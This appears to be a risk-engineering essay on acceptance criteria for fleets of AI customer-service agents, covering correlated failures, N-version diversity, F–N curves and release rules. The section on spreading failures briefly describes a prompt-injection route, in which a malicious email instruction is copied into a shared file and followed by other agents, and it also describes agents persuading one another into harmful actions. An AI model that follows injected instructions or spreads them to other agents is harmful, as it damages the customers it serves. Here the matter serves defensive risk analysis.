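A vendor can also limit the share of customers exposed by not giving them all the same agent. Suppose it builds ten versions of Fleet B, each serving 1,000 customers, and each version has a shared fault with probability 0.0005 a day, independent of the others.

| | One version | Ten versions |
|---|---|---|
| Customers per version | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Shared faults per year | 0.18 | 1.8 |
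| Victims per fault | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| Victims of shared faults per year | 1,825 | 1,825 |
| Chance of a year with no shared fault | 83% | 16% |

Splitting the fleet into ten versions doesn't change the expected harm, so it helps only someone who is averse to large events, perhaps because the vendor couldn't compensate 10,000 people at once. Both arrangements get the same score on a criterion line with a slope of −1, but with a slope of −2 the ten versions score a tenth as much. Two versions would fail on the same day about once in 240 years.

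Dividing the fleet into ten versions could even increase expected harm, because a vendor with a fixed budget can't test each version as thoroughly as it could test a single one. If the probability of a shared fault doubles as a result, the expected number of victims also doubles, to 3,650 a year.

Using several versions on every case, by contrast, can reduce expected harm. Three versions could each decide whether to grant a refund, and the agent would follow the majority. If their shared faults were independent, two or more would coincide on a given day with probability 3 × 0.0005², or about once in 3,650 years. The vendor would pay for three decisions instead of one. It could instead use two versions and send every disagreement to a person. Swedish railways once controlled signals with two programs and turned the lights red if the programs disagreed.

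Both arrangements depend on the versions failing independently.

### Whether separate versions fail separately

N-version programming is the use of several separately written programs for the same task. Knight and Leveson published the classic test of its main assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. They asked students at two American universities to each write a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with one another.

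Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. To avoid removing the same faults from every program, Knight and Leveson used a different set of tests for each. They then ran all 27 programs on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of an extensively tested reference program.

Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9% of the inputs. But on some inputs, eight programs failed together. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), a blog post about this experiment and a recent replication, reports that two or more programs failed on 1,255 inputs, compared with the 127 expected if they had failed independently. Ganssle quotes the researchers' conclusion that the independence model "has to be rejected at the 99% confidence level".

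Knight and Leveson had suspected that people working separately still make mistakes in the same places, because some parts of a problem are harder than others. When they asked the programmers which parts were hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar.

Supporters of N-version programming disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The experiment does have limits, since it used students and only one problem. Each program also produced 241 results per input, and one wrong result counted as a failure. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input in different ways, and comparing their outputs might detect this.

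In their June 2026 replication, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the same specification to AI coding agents from five vendors. According to Shape of Code, the agents wrote 23 programs in each of three programming languages, and 21 of the 69 failed the acceptance test. The table shows the number of inputs on which two or more programs failed.

| Programs | Expected if independent | Actual | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
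| Students, Pascal | 127 | 1,255 | 10 |
| Coding agents, Pascal | 6 | 426 | 71 |
| Coding agents, Python | 57 | 424 | 7 |
| Coding agents, Rust | 6 | 424 | 71 |

The actual totals for the three languages are almost identical, which suggests that the same few hundred inputs caused failures in all of them. If so, changing the language did not make the versions fail on different inputs. One possible reason is the shared specification, though the blog's author knows of no published study that tests this. For customer service agents, the company's refund policy is a shared specification, and ten versions of an agent could all misread the same ambiguous sentence.

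Diversity can still help despite these results. Suppose Fleet B ran three versions, and shared faults made two or more of them fail together 71 times as often as they would if their failures were independent. That would happen on about one day in 19,000, whereas a single version fails on one day in 2,000. This is only an illustration, because the experiments counted failures on the same input rather than on the same day, and they studied programs written by agents rather than agents at work.

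A vendor couldn't measure the real figure either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify an assumption of independence when the required reliability is very high. If two versions of Fleet B were independent, they would fail on the same day with probability 0.0005², or one in four million. By the rule of three, a vendor would need 12 million days (about 33,000 years) without a joint failure to show that the true probability is no higher.

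Using different models adds some diversity, but models from competing providers also make correlated errors, and there are few providers. If ten versions all ran on models from the three largest providers, at least four would share a provider. The vendor might gain more by separating other parts of the agents. For example, if half of Fleet B's shared faults come from bad prompt edits, the vendor could edit the prompt for one group of customers at a time, without building ten different agents.

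### Failures that spread between agents

A failure can also start in one agent and spread. For example, an agent might read a malicious instruction in an email and copy it into a shared file, where other agents read and follow it. Nagaraj and Lee model this kind of spread as an infection in a random network (Theorem 2.7).

Let β be the average number of other agents to which an affected agent passes the failure. If β is below 1, the failure dies out after reaching a few agents, however large the fleet is. With β = 0.8, it reaches five on average. If β is above 1, it may reach a large share S of the fleet, where

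S = 1 − e^(−βS).

The last term is the probability that the failure doesn't reach an agent through any of its links. With β = 2, S is about 0.8, so a failure could reach about 8,000 of 10,000 agents. It spreads that far only if it starts in the well-connected part of the network, which also happens with a probability of about 0.8, and otherwise it stays small.

If the vendor divides the fleet into m equal segments with no links between them, a failure that starts in one agent can reach at most S/m of the fleet. With ten segments, the limit falls from 8,000 agents to 800. Nagaraj and Lee's limit holds even if each agent has as many links within its segment as it previously had in the whole fleet. If the vendor only cut the links between segments, each agent would lose about nine tenths of its links, and β would fall from 2 to 0.2. The failure would then reach only one or two agents on average.

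The theorem is about very large fleets, and it assumes that links are random and that the failure passes along each one independently. A real fleet may have one coordinating agent that communicates with thousands of others, and a failure in that agent could spread much further than the average number of links suggests.

The most important assumption is that the failure starts in a single agent. In Fleet B, all 10,000 copies load the same bad prompt at once, so the fault doesn't spread from copy to copy, and cutting the links between them would not stop it. Nagaraj and Lee point out that an attacker who could start a failure in every segment would also defeat the division into segments.

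Segments must block messages as well as technical access. In one of Nagaraj and Lee's examples, an affected agent passes the failure to 0.8 others through technical links, such as shared passwords, and to 0.4 others by persuading them. The failure would die out with either route alone, but together they give β = 1.2, enough to reach 31% of the fleet. This assumes that persuaded agents can spread the failure by both routes. If they can only persuade others, these rates would not cause a large outbreak.

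### Actions that nobody can undo

Nagaraj and Lee's Theorem 2.11 concerns irreversible actions, such as deleting the only copy of a record. A shock occurs with probability s and affects a share g of the fleet. An affected agent takes the harmful action with probability φ, while any other agent takes it with a lower probability φ₀. Each such action does harm θ. Prevention, such as removing the agent's permission to delete records, has a strength c between 0 and 1 and eliminates that share of the extra risk. In a very large fleet, the expected shortfall per agent over the worst fraction w of days is

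θφ₀ + θg(φ − φ₀)(1 − c) × s/w,

provided that s is no larger than w.

For Fleet B, θ, φ and g are 1, and s and φ₀ are 0.0005. Without prevention, the formula gives 50% of cases wrong over the worst 0.1% of days, as before. Prevention that blocks nine tenths of the extra harmful actions reduces this to 5%, and so does exposing only a tenth of the fleet. Doing both reduces it to 0.55%.

Nagaraj and Lee leave detection out of their formula and conclude that it can't replace prevention, because they assume that detection happens only after the irreversible action and so can't change how often agents take it. That assumption is reasonable for a single deletion, or for 10,000 agents that all delete a record at midnight, but it is too strong for a fleet that acts throughout the day. If Fleet B deletes one record per case and the vendor notices after two hours, about 833 records are gone, but stopping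 the agent saves the other 9,167.

The theorem also assumes that the share of exposed agents is fixed. If agents can persuade one another to take the harmful action, limiting exposure becomes less effective. In Nagaraj and Lee's extension of the model, with β = 0.5, a fleet that starts with 10% of its agents exposed ends up with about 18% exposed.

A vendor can delay some actions so that it has time to detect a fault and undo the damage. The agent could mark a record for deletion and leave it recoverable for 24 hours. A vendor that discovered the fault after two hours could restore all 833 records. The delay does little harm when a customer closes an account, but it would not help with a message that has to go out at once, such as a reply that accidentally includes another customer's address.

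## How to write an acceptance criterion for a fleet

Staged releases, automatic stops and delayed deletions all take time or money, so a vendor needs a rule for deciding when it has done enough to release a fleet. A per-case error threshold can't separate Fleet A from Fleet B, because both get about 0.1% of cases wrong. A vendor could instead use a criterion line with a slope of −1 or −2, a limit on expected disutility, a cap on the largest event, or a limit on expected shortfall.

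As before, every scattered error counts as a separate event with one victim. Fleet A has 3,650 such events a year. Fleet B has about 1,824, plus 0.1825 events a year with 10,000 victims each.

### Five rules applied to the two fleets

The base of both lines is L = 3,650, which Fleet A just meets. A score above 1 fails.

| Rule | Fleet A | Fleet B |
|---|---|---|
| Line with slope −1, C(n) = 3,650/n | score 1 | score 0.5 |
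| Line with slope −2, C(n) = 3,650/n² | score 1 | score 5,000 |
| Expected disutility per year, α = 1 | 3,650 | 3,649 |
| Expected disutility per year, α = 1.4 | 3,650 | about 74,500 |
| Expected disutility per year, α = 2 | 3,650 | about 18.3 million |
| Largest credible event | 1 victim | 10,000 victims |
| Expected shortfall, worst 0.1% of days | about 22 victims | about 5,000 victims |

Under the neutral line, Fleet B passes with a factor of two to spare and looks like the safer fleet. It reaches half the limit at both n = 1 and n = 10,000, but the score depends only on the worst point of the curve. A vendor could exploit the weakness that Høj identified, because a fleet whose curve followed the line from 1 to 10,000 would still score 1 but would harm about 35,700 customers a year, nearly ten times as many as Fleet A.

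With a slope of −2, the limit for a complete failure is 3,650/10,000² = 0.0000365 a year, or once in about 27,000 years, and Fleet B exceeds that limit by a factor of 5,000. A fleet's score against this line also depends only on its worst point, and a vendor can lower the score by dividing one failure into several. If Fleet B's customers belong to 100 firms and the vendor reports a separate failure for each firm, the score drops from 5,000 to 50.

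Expected disutility, the sum of f × n^α over all events, depends on the whole curve, so a vendor gains nothing by spreading harm over events of different sizes. With α = 1 the two fleets score the same. With α = 1.4 Fleet B is about 20 times as bad as Fleet A, and with α = 2 about 5,000 times. But a high exponent gives everyday errors almost no weight. At α = 1.4 the shared fault accounts for 98% of Fleet B's total, so the vendor could let scattered errors rise tenfold, to about 18,000 a year, and increase the total by only 22%. Splitting an event into smaller ones also lowers the total whenever α is above 1.

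A cap on the largest credible event rejects Fleet B if the cap is below 10,000. The main fault of such a measure, which O'Donnell lists, is that it ignores likelihood, so a complete failure every month gets the same result as one every million years. The result then depends on what counts as "credible", and a vendor has an obvious interest in arguing that a complete failure doesn't. The vendor could also get around the cap by splitting its customers among ten subsidiaries of 1,000 each, all of which load the same prompt.

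Expected shortfall reflects both size and likelihood, but a vendor could hide the shared fault by averaging over a larger fraction of days, such as the worst 5%. A daily measure also misses slow faults. Suppose a bad line in Fleet A's prompt harms an extra 50 customers a day for 100 days, once in ten years. The event has 5,000 victims, but the expected shortfall over the worst 0.1% of days is still below 70. Setting a limit on shortfall also requires a model of the rare days, and Nagaraj and Lee say the central open problem is calibrating their model to real deployments.

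### Choosing an anchor and an exponent

Plotting a fleet's failures on an F–N curve doesn't add any aversion to catastrophe. Fleet B even does better against the neutral line above. Aversion comes only from the slope of the limit line or from its anchor, the point somebody has chosen as tolerable.

The 5,000-fold excess depends on both the slope of the limit line and the point where it starts. The line with slope −2 started at Fleet A's everyday errors and extended to events 10,000 times as large. Suppose a regulator instead starts with the largest event and decides that a complete failure is tolerable once in ten years, so C(10,000) = 0.1.

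| How the regulator uses the anchor | Fleet A's score | Fleet B's score |
|---|---|---|
| As a single point, with no limit on smaller events | 0 | 1.8 |
| Extended with slope −1, so L = 1,000 | 3.65 | 1.8 |
| Extended with slope −2, so L = 10 million | 0.0004 | 1.8 |

Fleet B now fails by a factor of less than two whatever the slope, while Fleet A's result depends heavily on it. The steep line allows ten million single-victim events a year, more than the 3.65 million cases the fleet handles, so it places no limit on scattered errors. Both fleets fail against the neutral line, Fleet A by a larger factor.

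The single point is the simplest way to express the preference for Fleet A. It applies only to large events, so it adds aversion to them without an exponent. A per-case threshold can cover the small ones. HSE's published criterion has this form.

HSE's later work also avoided an exponent. According to O'Donnell, its 2009 project drew three comparison lines through established anchor points, dividing the plot into four bands from "broadly acceptable" to "serious concern or intolerable". The lines included no explicit aversion to large accidents. A report for the project found some support for considering such aversion in the overall decision, but the balance of opinion was against building it into the numbers. The experiments reviewed by Rheinberger and Treich suggest something similar.

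### HSE's exponent of 1.4

Someone who still wants an exponent may choose 1.4 because it falls between 1 and 2 and seems to have official backing. HSE's screening tools for chemical sites apparently used it. The withdrawn guidance for inspectors doesn't state the exponent beside its limits for a weighted index, but readers can work it out from those limits.

For the boundary of the "uncomfortably high" region, HSE gives an index of about 500,000 and expected deaths of 75,000. The second figure, as noted earlier, fits HSE's line up to 1,000 deaths. For the boundary of the "broadly acceptable" region, it gives an index of 2,000 and expected deaths of 520, which fit a line 100 times lower that stops at 100 deaths. If the index is the sum of f × n^α, different exponents produce these values:

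| Exponent α | Index at the upper boundary | Index at the lower boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 300,000 | 1,300 |
| 1.4 | 520,000 | 1,900 |
| 1.5 | 920,000 | 2,700 |
| HSE's figures | about 500,000 | 2,000 |

Both boundaries point to 1.4. This is an inference from rounded numbers, but neither 1.3 nor 1.5 comes close.

HSE's staff had used a different index, the "risk integral", a few years before. Carter, Hirst and colleagues (2001) define it in *Numerical Risk Assessment and Land Use Planning* as the integral of F times N. An accident with N deaths and frequency f adds roughly f × N²/2 to it, so the effective exponent on N is 2. They say the formula includes "a substantial allowance for numerical risk aversion", which they consider appropriate for major hazards.

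By the time of the guidance, the exponent had apparently fallen from 2 to 1.4, and HSE already preferred expected deaths, which amounts to an exponent of 1. *QuickFN* (Fowler, Reston and colleagues, 2004) describes the tool that used the newer index and cites a 2002 paper by Hirst and Carter for the method. Neither Fowler and colleagues nor O'Donnell gives a value for the exponent or a reason to choose one.

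A vendor that adopted 1.4 would therefore be using a number from a rough screening tool for chemical sites. Under that number, Fleet B would also rate no better than a fleet that gets 2% of cases wrong independently.

### Estimating how often large failures occur

Every rule except the cap requires an estimate of how often Fleet B's shared fault will occur. Chemical engineers have the same problem, and some of their shortcuts for estimating frequencies work better for fleets than others.

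The shortcut in Carter and colleagues' paper uses only the worst accident at a site and assumes that the rest of the F–N curve rises from there with a slope of −1. Applied to Fleet B, it starts at 0.1825 events a year with 10,000 victims and gives about 17,900 victims a year, five times the true number. The assumption fails because Fleet B has no failures of intermediate size. A vendor doesn't need the shortcut, since it can count small errors from its own records.

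Fowler and colleagues found that the one-event method tended to overestimate the frequency of the largest accidents, so they modelled several of the possible accidents instead. A full study of a chlorine installation needed 51 scenarios, such as holes of various sizes in tanks and pipes. Five of these, all involving the storage tanks, reproduced the curve for accidents above a tenth of the maximum size. For a hydrogen fluoride installation, 12 of 69 scenarios were enough. The number of scenarios fell much less for a site with flammable materials, where even the worst accidents were less extensive.

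A vendor could try the same approach by listing the few defects that could reach most of its customers, such as a bad prompt edit, a flawed model update or a broken payment tool. For each defect, the vendor needs separate evidence on how often it occurs and how many customers it would harm before somebody stopped it.

Release histories are the best evidence of how often defects occur. Suppose a vendor runs five similar fleets and makes 20 releases a year to each, and that two of its 200 releases over two years contained a fault that could have failed every case. The estimated rate is 1% per release, or 0.2 a year for each fleet, which is close to Fleet B's true rate. But with only two faults, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.024 to 0.71 a year, or from once in 41 years to once in 17 months.

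That uncertainty affects some rules more than others. If the rest of Fleet B's record is accurate, its expected harm lies between about 2,100 and 9,000 victims a year, a fourfold range. With α = 1.4, its expected disutility lies between about 11,000 and 286,000, a 25-fold range. The second range is wider because the exponent gives the most weight to the frequency that the vendor knows least about. O'Donnell says more generally that weighted totals become less accurate because large events are so uncertain.

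Incident histories cover faults that don't come from a release, such as those caused by a supplier's change to a tool. A vendor should count these faults per year rather than per release.

If there is little failure history, the vendor has to ask experts, and the result depends on how it combines their estimates. Suppose three engineers expect a complete failure once in 2 years, once in 20 and once in 200. The average of their frequencies is 0.185 a year, or about once in five years, and comes almost entirely from the most pessimistic estimate. The geometric mean is once in 20 years. Under a limit of once in ten years, the fleet fails if the vendor uses the average but passes if it uses the geometric mean, so the vendor should choose the method before asking for estimates.

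Whoever estimates the fleet's risk may also want the fleet to pass. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, warn that a limit on estimated risk may encourage companies to produce artificially low estimates. A vendor's engineers, for example, have an incentive to believe that their own prompt edits are safe.

Evidence about the size of failures is easier to get because a vendor can produce it through fault injection. Engineers put a defect into a test copy of the fleet, replay realistic traffic, and count how many customers the defect would have harmed before the safeguards stopped it. They could add a line to the prompt telling the agents to refuse every refund, or make a tool return yesterday's prices. If they inject 50 faults and the safeguards stop all of them before 1,000 customers are harmed, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 6% on the share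 of such faults that would get through. This result doesn't measure how often faults occur, and it holds only for faults similar to those the engineers thought of.

Carter and colleagues point out that when uncertainty is wide, an analyst who has made cautious assumptions can accept a site whose risk is below the limit, but can't reach a decision if the risk is above it, because the excess may come from the caution. They also suggest giving more weight to the consequences of an event when its likelihood is very uncertain. For a fleet, this favours limiting the size of failures over refining estimates of their frequency.

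### What AI risk frameworks use now

Companies that develop the most advanced AI models mostly use capability thresholds to decide on safety measures. A capability threshold is a level of ability, such as being able to give serious help with a biological weapon, at which a model needs stronger safeguards. Koessler and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI, contrast it with a risk threshold, which limits how likely and severe a harm may be. They also describe compute thresholds, which use the amount of computation in training as an early filter. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations.

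A criterion line is a risk threshold because it sets a maximum frequency for every size of event. Risk thresholds are common in other industries. Koessler and colleagues cite US aviation, where failures that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely may occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In 2024 they found no AI company with a comparable limit. Sixteen companies had promised at a summit in Seoul that year to set thresholds for intolerable risks, but they could define these by capabilities instead of risk estimates.

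Koessler and colleagues consider risk thresholds better in principle than capability thresholds, because society ultimately cares about harm and not about what a model can do. But they describe current estimates of AI risk as highly unreliable, so they recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

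That advice is reasonable for biological weapons, where nobody has a record of 200 comparable releases, but it works less well for customer service fleets. Fleet A and Fleet B could run on the same model, so they would fall on the same side of any capability threshold, and the difference between them might come entirely from how each vendor edits its prompt. Ordinary faults are also frequent enough to leave a record. Even an estimate that could be wrong by a factor of several can identify a fleet that exceeds its limit a hundredfold.

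In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) find that safety practices for advanced AI often don't match established risk management and may even undermine it. Most of the AI standards they discuss predate general-purpose models. They mention methods that other researchers have adapted from nuclear power and aviation, but say such methods are still used comparatively little.

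Nobody appears to have published an F–N criterion for AI agents or a limit on how many customers a single failure may affect. The nearest figures, California's 50 deaths or serious injuries and the EU's 10% of a financial firm's clients, come from laws that don't limit how often such a failure may occur. Ziosi and colleagues give "no single failure shall cause loss of life" as an example of a safety goal. This is a verbal limit on event size, but it is a general example and wouldn't cover refunds.

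### An illustrative rule for release

The following rule combines a per-case limit with an event-size limit. It is only an illustration, for a fleet with 10,000 customers whose errors staff can usually put right. The vendor may release the fleet if it meets both conditions:

1. Wrong results of all kinds make up no more than 0.1% of cases, on the vendor's best estimate.
2. Events that harm 1,000 or more customers occur no more than once in 20 years, on a cautious estimate. All harm from one repairable defect counts as one event.

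The figure of 1,000 comes from the vendor's capacity to correct errors. If its staff can handle 45 extra cases a day, they need about 22 days to clear 1,000, assuming that customers can't reasonably wait much longer. The figure of 20 years has no such basis, so somebody has to judge what is tolerable, as ministers did for Canvey Island. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators are the most legitimate people to make that judgement for AI.

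The conditions use different estimates because a year's record is enough to estimate the rate of scattered errors accurately, but the estimated frequency of large events could still be several times too high or too low. A cautious estimate of that frequency prevents the vendor from passing simply because it has little data.

At their true rates, both fleets meet the per-case limit. Fleet A also meets the event-size limit, but Fleet B exceeds it by a factor of 3.65. Neither vendor knows the true rates, however. Suppose each vendor has the record of 200 releases described above, with no shared faults for Fleet A and two for Fleet B. Suppose also that all shared faults arrive with releases. The table gives the cautious estimate for events with 1,000 or more victims.

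| Evidence | Fleet A, events per year | Fleet B, events per year |
|---|---|---|
| Release history alone | 0.30 | 0.71 |
| Release history, plus 50 injected faults that all stopped in time | 0.018 | 0.043 |
| Limit | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Even Fleet A fails if release history is the only evidence. Two hundred clean releases show only that fewer than 1.5% of releases contain a shared fault, which at 20 releases a year could mean up to 0.3 shared faults a year. To pass on release history alone, the vendor would need 1,200 clean releases, which would take twelve years across its five fleets.

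Both vendors can pass much sooner by showing that their safeguards stop a fault before it spreads. If Fleet B's vendor introduces staged releases and an automatic stop, and these halt all 50 injected faults before they reach 1,000 customers, its cautious estimate falls to 0.71 × 0.06 ≈ 0.043. Fleet A's vendor would need only about 18 successful tests. Multiplying two cautious figures makes the result even more cautious, so a regulator could justify asking for somewhat less.

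The rule therefore gives vendors a reason to limit the size of failures, which they can test, instead of claiming a low failure rate that is mostly untestable. Unlike a per-case threshold, it also becomes stricter as a fleet grows. The safeguards have to stop a fault before it harms 1,000 customers, which is a tenth of the customers in a fleet serving 10,000 but only a hundredth in one serving 100,000.

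A vendor could still get around the criterion by choosing obvious faults to inject, so an outside tester should choose the faults and include slow ones that spoil only 3% of cases. Faults that don't arrive with releases need a separate estimate, which the vendor would have to add to the total.

The rule also leaves a gap just below 1,000 customers, since a fleet with no scattered errors could fail 999 customers at a time, more than three times a year, and meet both conditions. Above 1,000, the rule treats all events alike. A regulator could extend the limit with a slope of −1, so that a failure affecting all 10,000 customers may occur at most once in 200 years. But to show by the same method that Fleet B meets this limit, its vendor would have to inject about 430 faults without any of them reaching every customer.

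For irreversible actions, 1,000 victims is far too many. A vendor could set the limit at ten deleted accounts, for example, and enforce it with a technical block that only a person can lift. The vendor wouldn't need to estimate how often the fault occurs, because the limit holds at any frequency as long as the block works.

A vendor that can't yet meet the event-size limit can avoid waiting for years by releasing the agent to fewer than 1,000 customers and testing its safeguards before it adds more. These customers must share no prompt, model or tools with the vendor's other fleets.
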